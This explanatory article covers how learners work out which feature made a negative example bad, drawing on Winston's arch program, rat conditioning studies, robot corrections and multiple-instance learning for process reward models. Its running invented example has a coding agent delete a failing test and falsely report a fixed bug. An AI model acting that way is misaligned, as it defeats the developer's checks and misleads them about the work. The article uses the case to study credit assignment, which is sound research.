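# Which feature of a bad example is forbidden? How learners assign fault in negative demonstrations

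## Why does a bad example not say what was bad about it?

In machine learning, a negative example is a demonstration or an answer that someone has labelled unacceptable. Developers use negative examples to teach a system what to avoid. But a negative example usually differs from acceptable ones in many ways, and most of those differences are harmless. The learner cannot determine from the label "bad" alone which difference made the example unacceptable. If it picks the wrong one, it may avoid something useful and keep doing what the labeller objected to.

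The problem goes back at least to 1970, when it came up in a program that learned to recognise arches built from toy blocks. It matters more in practice now because of language-model agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task through a long series of actions, such as reading files and running commands. A longer attempt has more places where the fault could be.

### A coding agent and a payments bug

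Consider an invented example. An online shop charges customers who pay in yen a hundred times the right price. Its code multiplies every price by 100, which turns dollars into cents but makes no sense for yen, a currency without cents. A developer asks a coding agent to repair the bug, and the agent takes twelve steps:

1. It reads the bug report.
2. It searches the code for the function that converts prices.
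3. It opens the file that contains the function.
4. It runs the project's tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. The yen test fails.
5. It edits the function, but it changes the rounding and leaves the multiplication alone.
6. It runs the tests again. The yen test still fails.
7. It deletes the yen test.
8. It runs the remaining tests, and they all pass.
9. It tidies the layout of the file.
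10. It adds a line to the project's list of changes.
11. It saves the changes to the shared code.
12. It reports to the developer that it has fixed the bug.

A trajectory is the full record of such an attempt, with every action, tool call and observation in order. Each action or message by the agent is a step. The developer finds that yen customers still pay too much and marks the attempt "bad". This is a trajectory-level label, a single verdict on the whole record with none on the individual steps.

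A programmer who reads the list will suspect steps 5, 7 and 12 but cannot tell which of them the developer minded. Perhaps the developer would have forgiven the wrong edit if an honest report had followed it. A learner without a programmer's background is worse off, because nothing in the label makes step 7 more suspicious than step 9. Some developers hate it when an agent rearranges their files. A candidate fault is any feature, step or combination of these that could have made the trajectory unacceptable.

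Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries a task, receives a reward, a number that scores the result, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. On long tasks, the reward typically reflects only the final outcome. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, consider this too coarse to show what each decision contributed. The training program converts the reward into an advantage, a number that sets how strongly to encourage an action (if positive) or discourage it (if negative).

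A common way to compute the advantage is to have the agent attempt the same task several times, subtract the group's average score from each attempt's score, and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Suppose two of eight attempts repair the payments bug and score 1, while the other six fail and score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version of this formula in which all the decisions in an attempt share its outcome, apart from a penalty for invalid actions. Under this version, deleting the test and reading the bug report in a failed attempt both receive −0.58.

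Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each step contributed to a good or bad outcome. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a common assumption that actions close in time to a reward caused it. Applied to the payments bug, this assumption would put most of the blame on the final report and the least on the early steps, and the wrong edit at step 5 would get too little. Many researchers are working on better methods. A survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), covers 69 papers on credit assignment for language models from January 2024 to July 2026.

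### What each label rules out

Suppose that a single fault is enough to make a whole trajectory bad. The learner can then infer from a good label on a twelve-step trajectory that all twelve steps are acceptable, but from a bad label only that at least one step is at fault, not which one. Multiple-instance learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with labels of this kind.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) quantifies the asymmetry with an experiment in which the learner must work out which of 25 cells on a map are unsafe to enter. Each cell may be safe or unsafe, so there are 2<sup>25</sup> possible answers, about 33.6 million. A safe route through *T* cells shows that they are all safe, which divides the number of possible answers by up to 2<sup>*T*</sup>. After four safe demonstrations, 256 answers remain, so eight cells are still in doubt.

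The learner then adds unsafe routes. It infers that any route cheaper than the demonstrated one is unsafe, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it. These routes reduce the 256 possible answers to three. Bad examples can therefore be very informative, provided that good examples have already shown most of the cells in them to be safe. If a bad route contains only one doubtful cell, that cell must be unsafe. The last three answers remain because no cheaper route passes through only one of the last two doubtful cells. Either cell could be unsafe, or both, and more bad routes of the same sort would not help.

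One feature is not always enough to make an example bad. Deleting a test is legitimate if the test is out of date, and reporting success is fine if the report is true. The developer may object only to the combination of deleting a failing test and leaving the deletion out of the report. If twelve features of the bad trajectory might matter, there are 12 candidate faults when the fault must be a single feature, but 2<sup>12</sup> − 1 = 4,095 when it can be any combination of one or more features.

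Now the developer accepts another trajectory, which shares eleven of the twelve features. Any combination of only those eleven was present in an acceptable trajectory, so the learner can rule it out. That eliminates 2<sup>11</sup> − 1 = 2,047 combinations and leaves 2,048, all of which contain the twelfth feature. The learner now knows that the fault requires the twelfth feature, but not whether that feature is bad by itself or only in combination with others. If the learner also knows that a single feature is at fault, the twelfth is the only candidate left.

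An acceptable trajectory that shares only six of the twelve features rules out far fewer combinations, eliminating 63 and leaving 4,032. A second bad trajectory can also help if the same combination made both bad. If it shares the twelfth feature and only five of the others, the 2,048 combinations shrink to 2<sup>5</sup> = 32.

A near miss is a negative example that differs from an acceptable one in only one respect. Agents seldom produce near misses by accident, because later steps in a trajectory depend on earlier ones, so changing one decision can change several steps. If the edit at step 5 had been right, the yen test would have passed at step 6, the agent would have had no reason to delete it at step 7, and the report at step 12 would have been true.

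Searching the candidates can also take a long time. *Efficient Specialization of Relational Concepts* (VanLehn, 1989) describes Sierra, a program that learned procedures from examples. When one of its concepts wrongly matched a negative example, Sierra had to find which of 30 to 150 conditions would exclude the example. Processing a few negative examples often took 30 hours or more. A more compact way of storing the comparisons cut this to a minute or two, but the number of combinations still grew exponentially. The problem is NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect any method to solve every large case quickly.

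### Winston's arches

Patrick Winston's arch-learning program, from his 1970 doctoral thesis at MIT (published in 1975), avoided most of this search by restricting the negative examples. *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky and Papert, 1971) describes its lessons scene by scene. The teacher first shows the program an arch, two upright blocks with a third lying across them, and the program stores it as a network of objects and relations. In the second scene the uprights touch, and the teacher tells the program that this is not an arch. The program compares the two networks, finds the contact between the uprights, and attaches a "rejection pointer" to that relation to record that the uprights of an arch must not touch.

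In the third scene, another non-arch, the uprights do not support the top block. This time the program attaches an "enforcement pointer", which marks support as something an arch must have. In the fourth scene a wedge replaces the brick on top, and the teacher accepts it as an arch. The program then finds the smallest of its classes that contains both bricks and wedges, which is "prism", and allows any prism on top. Four scenes are enough because each rejected scene differs from an arch in one prominent way, and the program can turn that difference into a "must" or a "must not".

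When a bad example differs from the description in several ways, the learner can't tell how to correct the description. *A Survey of Induction Algorithms for Machine Learning* (Porter, 1983) explains that more than one feature might account for the miss, and that there may be several ways to tighten each relation. Winston's method therefore accepts only near misses as negative examples, while acceptable examples may differ from the description in any number of ways because they only loosen it. If a near miss still leaves more than one difference to choose from, the program ranks them, acts on the highest-ranked one, and goes back to try another if a later example contradicts the result.

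The program does not learn the ranking from the examples. Minsky and Papert point out that in building with blocks, support and contact ought to count for more than colour or particular shapes, and that a different activity might need different priorities. They also warn that examples in the wrong order could put the program "irreparably off the track".

*Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* (McLure, Friedman and Forbus, 2015) lists among the limitations of Winston's system that the teacher had to label the near misses and know how the program represented the concept internally. The second requirement is harder to meet. To a person, pushing two blocks together is one change, but a program may record it as several, such as a new contact and a new adjacency. Someone who labels an agent's trajectories has a similar problem and knows much less about what the model represents.

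Later researchers removed some of these demands. In *Analysis of an Extended Concept-Learning Task* (1977), Young, Plotkin and Linz replaced Winston's single description with two bounds. The lower bound covers what the learner already knows to be an instance of the concept, and only acceptable examples move it. The upper bound limits how general the concept can be, and only non-examples move it. In *The Winston-Plotkin-Young-Linz Learning Program* (1981), Bundy calls the region between them a grey area, where the program cannot yet classify an example.

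With the two bounds, and under suitable assumptions, the order of the examples no longer affects the outcome. If all the acceptable examples come first, the learner never has to take back a choice. This fits the counts above, because acceptable examples rule out harmless differences as possible faults before the learner has to assign fault. Contradictory evidence remained a problem, and Bundy's version would respond to it by trying to remake an earlier choice and then, according to its manual, "collapse in a heap".

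The next improvement was a program that finds near misses for itself. *Learning concepts from sketches via analogical generalization and near-misses* (McLure, Friedman and Forbus, 2010) presents a learner that works from hand-drawn sketches. Given a new positive or negative example, it searches its memory for the most similar example of the opposite kind. If the two are similar enough, it lists their differences. Features found only in the positive example become possible requirements, and features found only in the negative one become possible grounds for exclusion.

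The researchers tested the program on 44 sketches of arches, bridges, triangles and other things. It classified 79% correctly using similarity alone and 86% when it also used near misses. Wrongly accepted sketches fell from eight to two, but wrongly rejected ones rose from one to four. These numbers are small, but the new errors are the kind one would expect, because the program at first treats every difference it finds as important. In one comparison, the arch had a wedge on top, while the non-arch had a block on top and touching uprights. From this the program derived a rule that every arch needs a wedge. It drops such a rule only when it is shown a similar arch with a different top.

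The 2015 version, ALIGN, did better on concepts from the maps of a strategy game, such as isthmus, strait and bay. Its best accuracy was 77%, against 62% for the same program without near misses. The gain depended on how similar two examples had to be before the program compared them. McLure and colleagues explain that with a loose standard, the program produces more hypotheses, most of them about incidental differences. The program no longer needs a teacher to pick out the near misses, but its examples must still include some that are closely matched.

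### Which step, which property, how wide a class

Suppose the developer in the payments example points to step 7. The agent now knows which step was at fault, but not which property of the step made it so. At step 7 the agent deleted a file, the file was a test, the test was failing, and the agent did not ask first. Any of these could be the reason, and they lead to different rules. An agent that learns never to delete files will leave obsolete ones in place, while one that learns always to ask first may delete the next failing test after a hurried "yes" from the developer. The same ambiguity arises when developers train models on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, unless the two answers differ in only one respect.

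The learner must also work out how wide a class of similar acts to avoid. Suppose it has understood that step 7 was bad because it removed evidence that the code was broken. The agent could remove the same evidence by telling the test program to skip the yen test, or by rewriting the test to expect the wrong price. The class of behaviour that the learner comes to avoid, its inferred prohibition, can be too narrow or too broad even when the learner has identified the right step and the right property. An agent with too narrow a prohibition keeps the yen test but changes the number in it, while an agent with too broad a prohibition refuses to change any test, including tests that are wrong.

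## How do animals, people and robots choose among the possible faults?

A learner told only that an example is bad needs some other reason to suspect one feature more than another. Winston's program had a ranking of differences that did not come from its examples. Animals, people and robots also favour some explanations over others. Experimenters can find out which by presenting several possible faults at once and watching what the learner avoids afterwards.

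Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows why these preferences matter so much. The odds between two explanations after new evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is under the first explanation than under the second. Suppose an agent considers the deleted test at step 7 ten times as likely to be the fault as the tidied file at step 9. Either fault would have led the developer to mark the trajectory "bad", so the label leaves the odds at ten to one. Which step the agent blames therefore depends on its prior, meaning what it assumed before it saw the label.

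### Sweet water and bright, noisy water

In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats sweet water to drink, accompanied by a light and a noise. They then made some of the rats ill and gave others an electric shock. As Garcia (1981) recalls, the shocked rats avoided only water that came with the light and noise, while the rats that had been ill avoided only sweet water.

The rats connected illness with taste, and pain with light and noise. If the taste had simply been easier to notice, both groups should have avoided it. Garcia and other colleagues later repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Rats that were shocked avoided pellets of a particular size, and rats that were made ill avoided pellets with a particular taste.

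The 1966 experiment changed how psychologists thought about biological limits on learning, but *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, a historical review, points out that the experiment lacked important controls, which later research supplied. For example, an experiment of this kind has to rule out that illness makes rats wary of sweet tastes even if they tasted nothing sweet beforehand. The result alone also can't show that the preference is inborn, because laboratory rats have eaten many meals before an experiment begins and could have learned from them that food sometimes causes illness while lights do not.

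Rats can learn to avoid a taste even when illness follows it by several hours. Researchers have not found learning over delays of four to six hours in other situations. This makes sense if learners expect different delays for different kinds of harm, since poison takes time to work and a blow hurts at once.

### Late punishment and stated reasons

Moffitt (1982), in *Relevance to Delinquency/Deterrence of the Learning Theory Model of Punishment*, reviewed laboratory experiments to see what they might imply for young offenders. In a typical experiment, a hungry animal learns to press a bar for food, and the experimenter then punishes the pressing until the animal does it less often. Most kinds of punishment suppress a behaviour better the sooner they follow it. A delay also adds candidate faults, because the animal does other things in the meantime.

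Courts punish people weeks or months after the act, but can tell offenders what the punishment is for. Moffitt suggests that language might help to overcome the delay. She cites experiments in which people learned to suppress a behaviour more easily when they knew it was the one being punished. She also expects punishment to work faster on people than on animals, because an animal needs several trials to discover which action brings the punishment, whereas a teenager can know the rule before breaking it. Moffitt quotes the legal scholar Johannes Andenaes, who contrasted such an offender with a "confused rat or pigeon" trying to make sense of a psychologist's manipulations.

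The evidence for this is limited. Moffitt acknowledges that few of the human experiments involved ordinary adolescents or young offenders. She also quotes the psychologist Justin Aronfreed, who warned that most experiments on children used tasks, such as choosing between a "correct" toy and a "forbidden" one, that are poorly suited to showing whether punishment can suppress something a child strongly wants to do.

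*Disciplining young children*, a review of research on parents' explanations, concludes that under most circumstances verbal explanations and instructions do not change young children's problem behaviour. This need not contradict the experiments Moffitt cites, because a child may understand that hitting was the problem and hit again anyway. An explanation can identify the act at fault without giving the child a motive to stop. An observer who sees only the repeated behaviour can't tell whether the child misunderstood or didn't care.

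### Is a punishment a message or a price?

People who punish or reward a learner usually expect it to work out what they mean. To study this, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked people to train virtual dogs in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. The dog stands in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three grid of tiles. It should follow a path two tiles up and two tiles right to a house, and stay out of a garden that covers the other four tiles. After each move, the participant gives feedback on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (treats), with scolding, nothing and praise in between.

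A dog could use these responses in two ways. It could treat them as messages about which moves the teacher considers correct, so that a scolding means "wrong move". Or it could try to get the highest total reward, as a standard reinforcement learner does. It would then accept a scolding if the rewards that followed outweighed it.

Suppose a teacher gives a dog +1 for every correct move and −1 for every wrong one. The dog earns 3 points by walking up, up and right along the path. It then loses 2 points by taking two steps down into the garden, and earns 1 by stepping left out of it. It is now back where it started with a net gain of 2 points, and can go round again. Walking straight to the house earns 4 points but ends the round. A dog that interprets the teacher's responses as messages about which moves are correct learns the route, but a dog that tries to collect points has reason to keep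 circling if it has time and values later rewards enough.

In the first experiment, 39 participants responded to each of the 24 possible moves separately, and their average total for this loop was +1.20. Participants also said how they thought a dog would weigh scoldings against praise or shocks against biscuits. By those answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would find rewarding. The result held in a follow-up that separated physical from verbal feedback. There, 36 of 40 participants created such a loop with shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and 35 of 40 did so with scolding and praise.

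In another experiment, 180 participants each trained a dog for ten game days, with different learning programs controlling the dogs. Participants taught the whole task to the programs that treated feedback as messages. The programs that maximised reward learned to stay on the path, but they kept collecting rewards there and did not reliably enter the house. Even after seeing this, participants did not reduce the rewards for moves along the way. The task was not too hard for these programs, since simulated teachers who rewarded only arrival at the house succeeded with all of them.

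These failures came from generous rewards for partial progress, so they are only indirect evidence about how learners misread bad examples. But the loop includes two faulty moves, both punished, and a reward-maximising dog will still make them if the total reward is high enough. In *Punishment*, another study of whether people treat punishment as an incentive or a message, participants expected a punishment that took nothing from the offender to work as well as one that did, provided it communicated something.

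A learner that looks for a message can still misread it. Ho and colleagues found that 15 of their first 39 participants roughly followed the expected pattern of rewarding correct moves and punishing wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house. They apparently meant that the path was allowed. A dog that assumed every reward marked a correct move would conclude that it should walk away from the house.

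### What did the person mean by the push?

Someone who sees a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee too high above a table can push the arm down. The push may also tilt the cup or bring it closer to the person, so the robot has to decide which of these changes the person intended.

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, extended a method that they had presented in 2018. Their robot scores a path by a few features, such as how close the cup is to the table and how upright it is. Each feature has a weight that represents how much the person cares about it. When the person pushes, the robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push and assumes that the person would prefer the result. It then adjusts the weight *θ<sub>i</sub>* of each feature *i*:

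new *θ<sub>i</sub>* = old *θ<sub>i</sub>* + *α* × (*Φ<sub>i</sub>* on the person's path − *Φ<sub>i</sub>* on the robot's path)

Here *Φ<sub>i</sub>* is the total of the feature along a path, and *α* sets how much the robot learns from one push. Suppose *α* is 0.5 and a push raises the total for closeness to the table by 0.6 but lowers the total for uprightness by 0.2. The robot adds 0.3 to the weight for closeness and subtracts 0.1 from the weight for uprightness. The first change is what the person wanted, but the second makes the robot less careful about spilling the coffee.

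In the alternative version, the robot assumes that each correction concerns a single feature. It finds the feature that changed most, updates that weight by the same formula, and leaves the others alone. In the example, it would add 0.3 to the weight for closeness and leave the weight for uprightness unchanged. The person can still correct a different feature a moment later. The robot uses the largest change as a shortcut because a fuller calculation of which feature the person probably meant would be difficult while the arm is moving. The researchers put all the features on a common scale so the robot can compare their changes.

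This assumption is a form of sparsity, the expectation that only a few of the possible features matter. It helps when corrections are imprecise. In simulations, a simulated person who wanted the cup lower also tended to pull it towards their body by accident. They had to correct the robot during 5.24 time steps on average when it updated every weight, and during 3.56 when it updated one at a time. When the simulated person made perfect corrections, the two versions performed identically.

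Twelve people then tried both versions on a real arm. In one task the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both features were wrong, the robot that updated one weight at a time ended up with weights closer to the intended ones. When only the height was wrong, that robot did better on the cup's angle but worse on its height, which was the feature participants were trying to correct.

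Surprisingly, the method had trouble with the task in which exactly one feature was wrong. This may be because some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the robot learned nothing about height from them. On both tasks, though, the robot changed its weights in the wrong direction less often with this method, and participants thought it was less likely to learn the wrong thing. The total time they spent on corrections and the total force they used did not differ significantly.

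Sometimes the right feature is missing from the robot's list. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person's push that none of the robot's known features explains. The robot attributes it to one of them anyway, and wrongly learns to move closer to the table. Tracking uncertainty does not solve this if the robot never considers that all its known explanations might be wrong. Bobu and colleagues therefore have the robot estimate whether the push is relevant to any feature it knows. A robot that detects such a gap can also ask the person to teach it the missing feature by moving the robot's arm, for example away from a laptop.

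A learner may also draw conclusions from the absence of a correction. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), which studied 60 people supervising a robot, earlier methods assumed that people can accurately predict whether a correction is necessary and that they intervene only when the robot's objective differs significantly from their own. If the developer in the payments example objects to step 7 but says nothing about the wrong edit in step 5, a learner with these assumptions may treat that edit as acceptable. But the developer may just have stopped reading the record after finding the deleted test.

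### When the prior points to the wrong fault

Sparsity, closeness in time and a plausible mechanism all help a learner because they reflect how faults usually arise. Each can mislead the learner in an unusual case, and another label of the same kind may not correct the mistake.

A developer might object to an agent deleting a failing test only if the agent doesn't mention it. An agent that expects a single fault might blame the deletion and leave out-of-date tests in place from then on. If it instead blames the report of success, it might stop reporting success even when the report would be true.

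Assigning fault by closeness in time can do more damage. Suppose that at step 12 the agent had admitted that the yen test was failing and that it had deleted the test. The developer reads this and immediately marks the attempt "bad". An agent that blames the most recent step will learn to avoid honest reports, even though the report was the only part of the attempt the developer would have wanted to keep.

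Some of Garcia's rats avoided harmless sweet water after X-rays had made them ill, because the water was a plausible cause. A coding agent with a programmer's knowledge could make the same kind of mistake. If the developer had already agreed that the yen test could go, and marked the attempt "bad" because the tidying at step 9 disrupted a colleague's work on the same file, the agent would still suspect step 7.

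## What can be learned when only the whole trajectory is labelled bad?

A learner with a wrong prior cannot correct it from a single bad trajectory, but may be able to correct it from many. If the developer objects to deleting failing tests, every trajectory with such a deletion will get a bad label, while tidying a file will appear in both good and bad trajectories. Research on multiple-instance learning has established the conditions under which a learner can use this difference to find the fault, but agents often don't meet them.

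### Keys, molecules and trajectories

*Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997) introduced the problem with a story about a locksmith who wants to know what shape a key must have to open an office's supply room. Everyone in the office has a key chain, and one key on each chain opens the room. But the staff hand over their whole key chains without pointing out the right key, and the locksmith can't try the keys in the lock.

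A drug molecule works by binding to a larger molecule, and it can only do so in certain shapes. Because its bonds rotate, it can take many shapes. A laboratory test shows whether the molecule binds, but not which shape allowed it to bind. If the molecule does not bind, the chemist can rule out all of its shapes at once.

In the standard terms, the molecule or key chain is a bag, and each shape or key is an instance. The standard assumption is that a bag is positive if and only if it contains at least one positive instance. With 1 for positive and 0 for negative, the label of a bag *B* with instances *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>n</sub>* is:

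*y*(*B*) = max{*y*(*x*<sub>1</sub>), …, *y*(*x<sub>n</sub>*)}

"Positive" means only that the bag contains what the learner is meant to detect. The payments trajectory is a bag of twelve steps, and if one of them is forbidden, the bag is positive, even though the developer calls the trajectory bad.

Dietterich and colleagues tested how well several algorithms could predict whether a molecule smells of musk, using one set of 92 molecules and another of 102. Each algorithm looked for a "box", a range of allowed values for each measurement of a molecule's shape. One algorithm treated every shape of a musky molecule as responsible for the smell, and it did very poorly. The best one started from a single shape and grew a box until it covered at least one shape of every musky molecule and no shape of any other. Its predictions were correct 89% of the time.

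Bad labels still rule out much less than good ones. If the developer might forbid any of twelve kinds of step, there are 4,096 possible sets of rules, and a trajectory that contains all twelve kinds and is labelled bad eliminates only the set that forbids nothing.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* proposes getting more out of bad examples by having the program generate them, changing a single point in a route known to be safe. If the new route is unsafe, this can eliminate half of the remaining possibilities. In the map experiment, unsafe routes cut the possible answers from 262,144 to 11,648 after one safe demonstration. But a developer who labels an agent's past attempts can't choose how they differ.

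### Drawing one step from each trajectory

Blum and Kalai (1998), in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, showed how to turn the problem into the more familiar one of learning with one-sided noise, where all the labelling errors go in the same direction. The learner draws one step at random from each trajectory, gives it the trajectory's label and discards the rest. A step from a good trajectory gets the right label because every step in that trajectory is acceptable. A faulty step also gets the right label because any trajectory containing it is bad. The only errors are harmless steps from bad trajectories, which get labelled bad.

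Suppose each of twelve steps has an independent 5% chance of being faulty. A faulty step always gets a bad label, but a harmless step also gets one if at least one of the other eleven steps is faulty, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95<sup>11</sup>, or about 43%.

A single bad label is weak evidence that a step is faulty. About 46% of the trajectories are bad, so only about 11% of the steps with a bad label are faulty (0.05 / 0.46). But evidence from different trajectories adds up quickly. If the learner draws the same harmless kind of step from ten different trajectories, the chance that all ten have a bad label is about 1 in 4,500.

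Blum and Kalai proved that a learner that can efficiently learn a type of rule from examples with one-sided random noise can also learn it efficiently from bags whose instances are independent. This result applies widely because, as Diochnos, Sloan and Turán (2012) note, every problem known to be efficiently learnable in the standard theoretical model is also known to be learnable with this kind of noise, although nobody had proved that this must always be so.

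Longer trajectories make the problem harder. With 50 steps instead of twelve, a harmless step gets a bad label 92% of the time, so the learner needs more examples to tell it from a faulty one. A model that predicts the more likely label would then call every step bad. It could still rank the steps correctly, because faulty steps get a bad label 100% of the time. *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions* proves results about this kind of ranking and finds, in tests on 55 data sets, that ordinary supervised methods can rank both instances and bags well. A ranking may be enough for a developer deciding which steps to inspect first.

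### Judging the trajectory and finding the step

The calculation above assumes the steps are independent. Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, dropped this assumption and asked how many labelled bags a learner needs to classify new bags. They found that, for any type of rule, the number grows only poly-logarithmically with the size of the bag, meaning no faster than a power of its logarithm.

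For rules with yes-or-no answers, the reason is a counting argument. A rule's labels for the instances determine the labels of the bags, so with *m* bags of *r* instances each, the rules cannot label the bags in more ways than they can label the *m* × *r* instances. A standard theorem limits that number to (*emr*/*d*)<sup>*d*</sup>, where *e* is about 2.718 and *d*, a measure of the rules' flexibility, is the largest number of instances they can label in every possible way.

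To label *m* bags in every possible way, the rules must produce 2<sup>*m*</sup> labellings, so 2<sup>*m*</sup> can be at most (*emr*/*d*)<sup>*d*</sup>. If *d* is 10, *m* can be at most 80 for bags of 12 instances and 92 for bags of 24. Doubling the length of the trajectories adds only a little flexibility, and the number of examples a learner needs depends mainly on flexibility.

Finding a good rule may still take too much computing time. Sabato and Tishby cite an earlier proof that no algorithm can learn boxes like those in the musk experiment in a time that stays manageable as both the bags and the number of measurements grow. The proof applies when instances may depend on one another, and it assumes that two classes of problems, RP and NP, are different, as most computer scientists believe. It does not rule out efficient learning of other rules, and Sabato and Tishby give an efficient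 method for classifying bags that works whenever a learner for single instances can handle one-sided errors.

Even a perfect classifier of bags may not identify the bad instance. Sabato and Tishby give an example in which every bag contains one positive and one negative instance. All the bags are positive, so their labels don't help tell the two instances apart.

The same can happen when the learner also has good trajectories. Suppose the agent always tidies the file after it deletes a failing test, and never tidies it otherwise. The rules "bad if it deletes a failing test" and "bad if it tidies the file" both classify every trajectory correctly. A developer who tests them on new trajectories from the same agent will find no difference. But if the agent learns the second rule, it may stop tidying and keep deleting tests, and the developer can detect the mistake only after that change.

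### When steps depend on one another

Because an agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones, some harmless steps appear almost only in bad trajectories. For example, an agent has reason to admit that a repair failed only if it did, so a learner that compares good and bad trajectories may treat the honest admission as the fault.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, state a condition that excludes such cases. For any set of harmless instances, the probability that a bag contains one of them and is bad, divided by the probability that it contains one of them and is good, must not exceed a fixed number *M*. If *M* is 99, at least one in a hundred of the bags with these instances must be good. In the calculation with twelve independent steps, the ratio for any single harmless step was only about 0.76 (0.43 / 0.57), but it is infinite for an admission that appears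 only in failed attempts.

Jia and colleagues wanted to use only the correctness of the final answer to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. They worked mainly on mathematics problems. They assumed that a solution is correct only if every step is correct. This is the standard assumption of multiple-instance learning, with bad solutions as the positive bags.

Their instances are prefixes, each running from the start of the trajectory up to some step, instead of single steps. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too, so the labels change from good to bad at most once. The learner then only has to find the first error. If that error was the deletion at step 7, the trajectory was already bad before an honest admission at step 12, and an accurate model would not place the first error at the admission.

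The condition on *M* still matters. If an agent never repairs a bug involving yen, even the prefix in which it reads the bug report occurs only in bad trajectories, so the labels provide no evidence that reading the report was harmless.

Prefixes also cause a new problem, because the last one contains the whole trajectory. Jia and colleagues first tried max pooling, which follows the standard assumption exactly by using the highest prefix score as the trajectory's score. But the model soon learned to give almost every prefix a score near zero and to raise the score sharply at the last step. It had become an outcome reward model, which scores only the finished answer. Its accuracy at finding errors improved at first and then collapsed.

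They replaced the maximum with a weighted average. If *p<sub>t</sub>* is the model's estimate of the probability that the prefix ending at step *t* contains an error, the score of a trajectory with *T* steps is:

score = Σ *w<sub>t</sub>* *p<sub>t</sub>*, where *w<sub>t</sub>* = exp(*p<sub>t</sub>*/*α*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*p<sub>j</sub>*/*α*)

Both sums run over all *T* prefixes. Prefixes that look worse get more weight, but every prefix gets some. The temperature *α* sets how even the weights are. The formula is close to the maximum when *α* is very small and close to a plain average when *α* is very large.

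Suppose the fault is at step 7 of 12. An accurate model gives the first six prefixes a score of 0.1 and the last six 0.9. A collapsed model gives 0.9 to the last prefix and 0.1 to all the others. The pooled scores are:

| Pooling method | Accurate model | Collapsed model |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Weighted sum, *α* = 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Weighted sum, *α* = 1 | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The trajectory is bad, so training pushes the pooled score towards 1. Max pooling rates the two models equally, while the weighted sum rates the accurate one higher. But the weighted sum also pushes up the scores of the six harmless prefixes. Only good trajectories with similar beginnings push them down again, so harmless prefixes must sometimes lead to good results.

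Jia and colleagues proved that, under the condition on *M* and with a small enough *α*, only the correct labelling of the instances minimises the expected error on bags, apart from instances that almost never occur. The theorem describes the best possible solution but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. An early wrong guess about the fault can reinforce itself, because a prefix with a high score gets more weight and the next update raises its score further. To reduce this effect, Jia and colleagues treat the weights as fixed when calculating each update. In one comparison, this raised the model's score on an error-finding test from 62.5 to 64.3 out of 100.

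### How well does the method find errors?

That test, ProcessBench, consists of solutions to mathematics problems in which people have marked the first error, if there is one. A model must find that error or recognise that the solution has none. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without them, averaged over four sets of problems.

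The main experiments used about 445,000 solutions, labelled only by whether the final answer was right. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.2, against 38.1 for the best competing method trained without human step labels. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 37.6, against 30.9.

These averages combine very different results on easy and hard problems. The larger model found the first error in 51% of the wrong solutions to simple arithmetic problems, but in only 11% of the wrong solutions to problems from one olympiad-level set. It still recognised 85% of the correct solutions in that set, so its failures were mostly missed errors.

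Jia and colleagues also needed some step labels to choose *α*. The training data had none, so they tried twenty values on one of the four ProcessBench sets and kept the best, which was 1. Other data needed very different values, 0.2 in one case and 0.03 in another. A developer with only trajectory-level labels would have no direct way to tell which value works best for finding the faulty steps.

The method did much better when the trajectory-level labels were accurate. Another experiment used 30,000 training solutions in which people had marked the first error. Jia and colleagues labelled a solution bad if it contained any error and then discarded the marks. A model trained on these labels scored 64.3, close to the score of a model trained on the marks. The experiment also used a different model from the main experiments, so better labels may not explain the whole improvement.

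In a repeat of the comparison on questions from 14 fields, including law, chemistry and psychology, the model without step labels scored 46.0 and the one with step labels scored 49.4. Both often reported errors in sound answers. The model without step labels found the first error in 76% of the flawed answers but recognised only 33% of the sound ones as free of errors. With step labels, the figures were 77% and 36%.

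A correct final answer does not guarantee correct reasoning. A solution can contain two errors that cancel out, and a developer may accept a repair without noticing that the agent deleted a test. The learner then wrongly treats every step as acceptable. Jia and colleagues replaced up to 20% of the correct training solutions with flawed ones but kept the "correct" labels. At 20%, the score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. However, these errors were spread over many solutions. If a developer overlooks the same kind of deletion every time, the learner has no evidence against it.

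Agents can also undo their mistakes. If the agent deletes the yen test at step 7 and restores it at step 9, the prefix that ends at step 7 is bad, but the finished trajectory may be fine. Jia and colleagues suggest, but do not test, scoring only the reasoning that still stands after each correction. This would not suit faults that an agent can't undo, such as sending a customer's data to the wrong person.

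### Can an agent avoid a fault without locating it?

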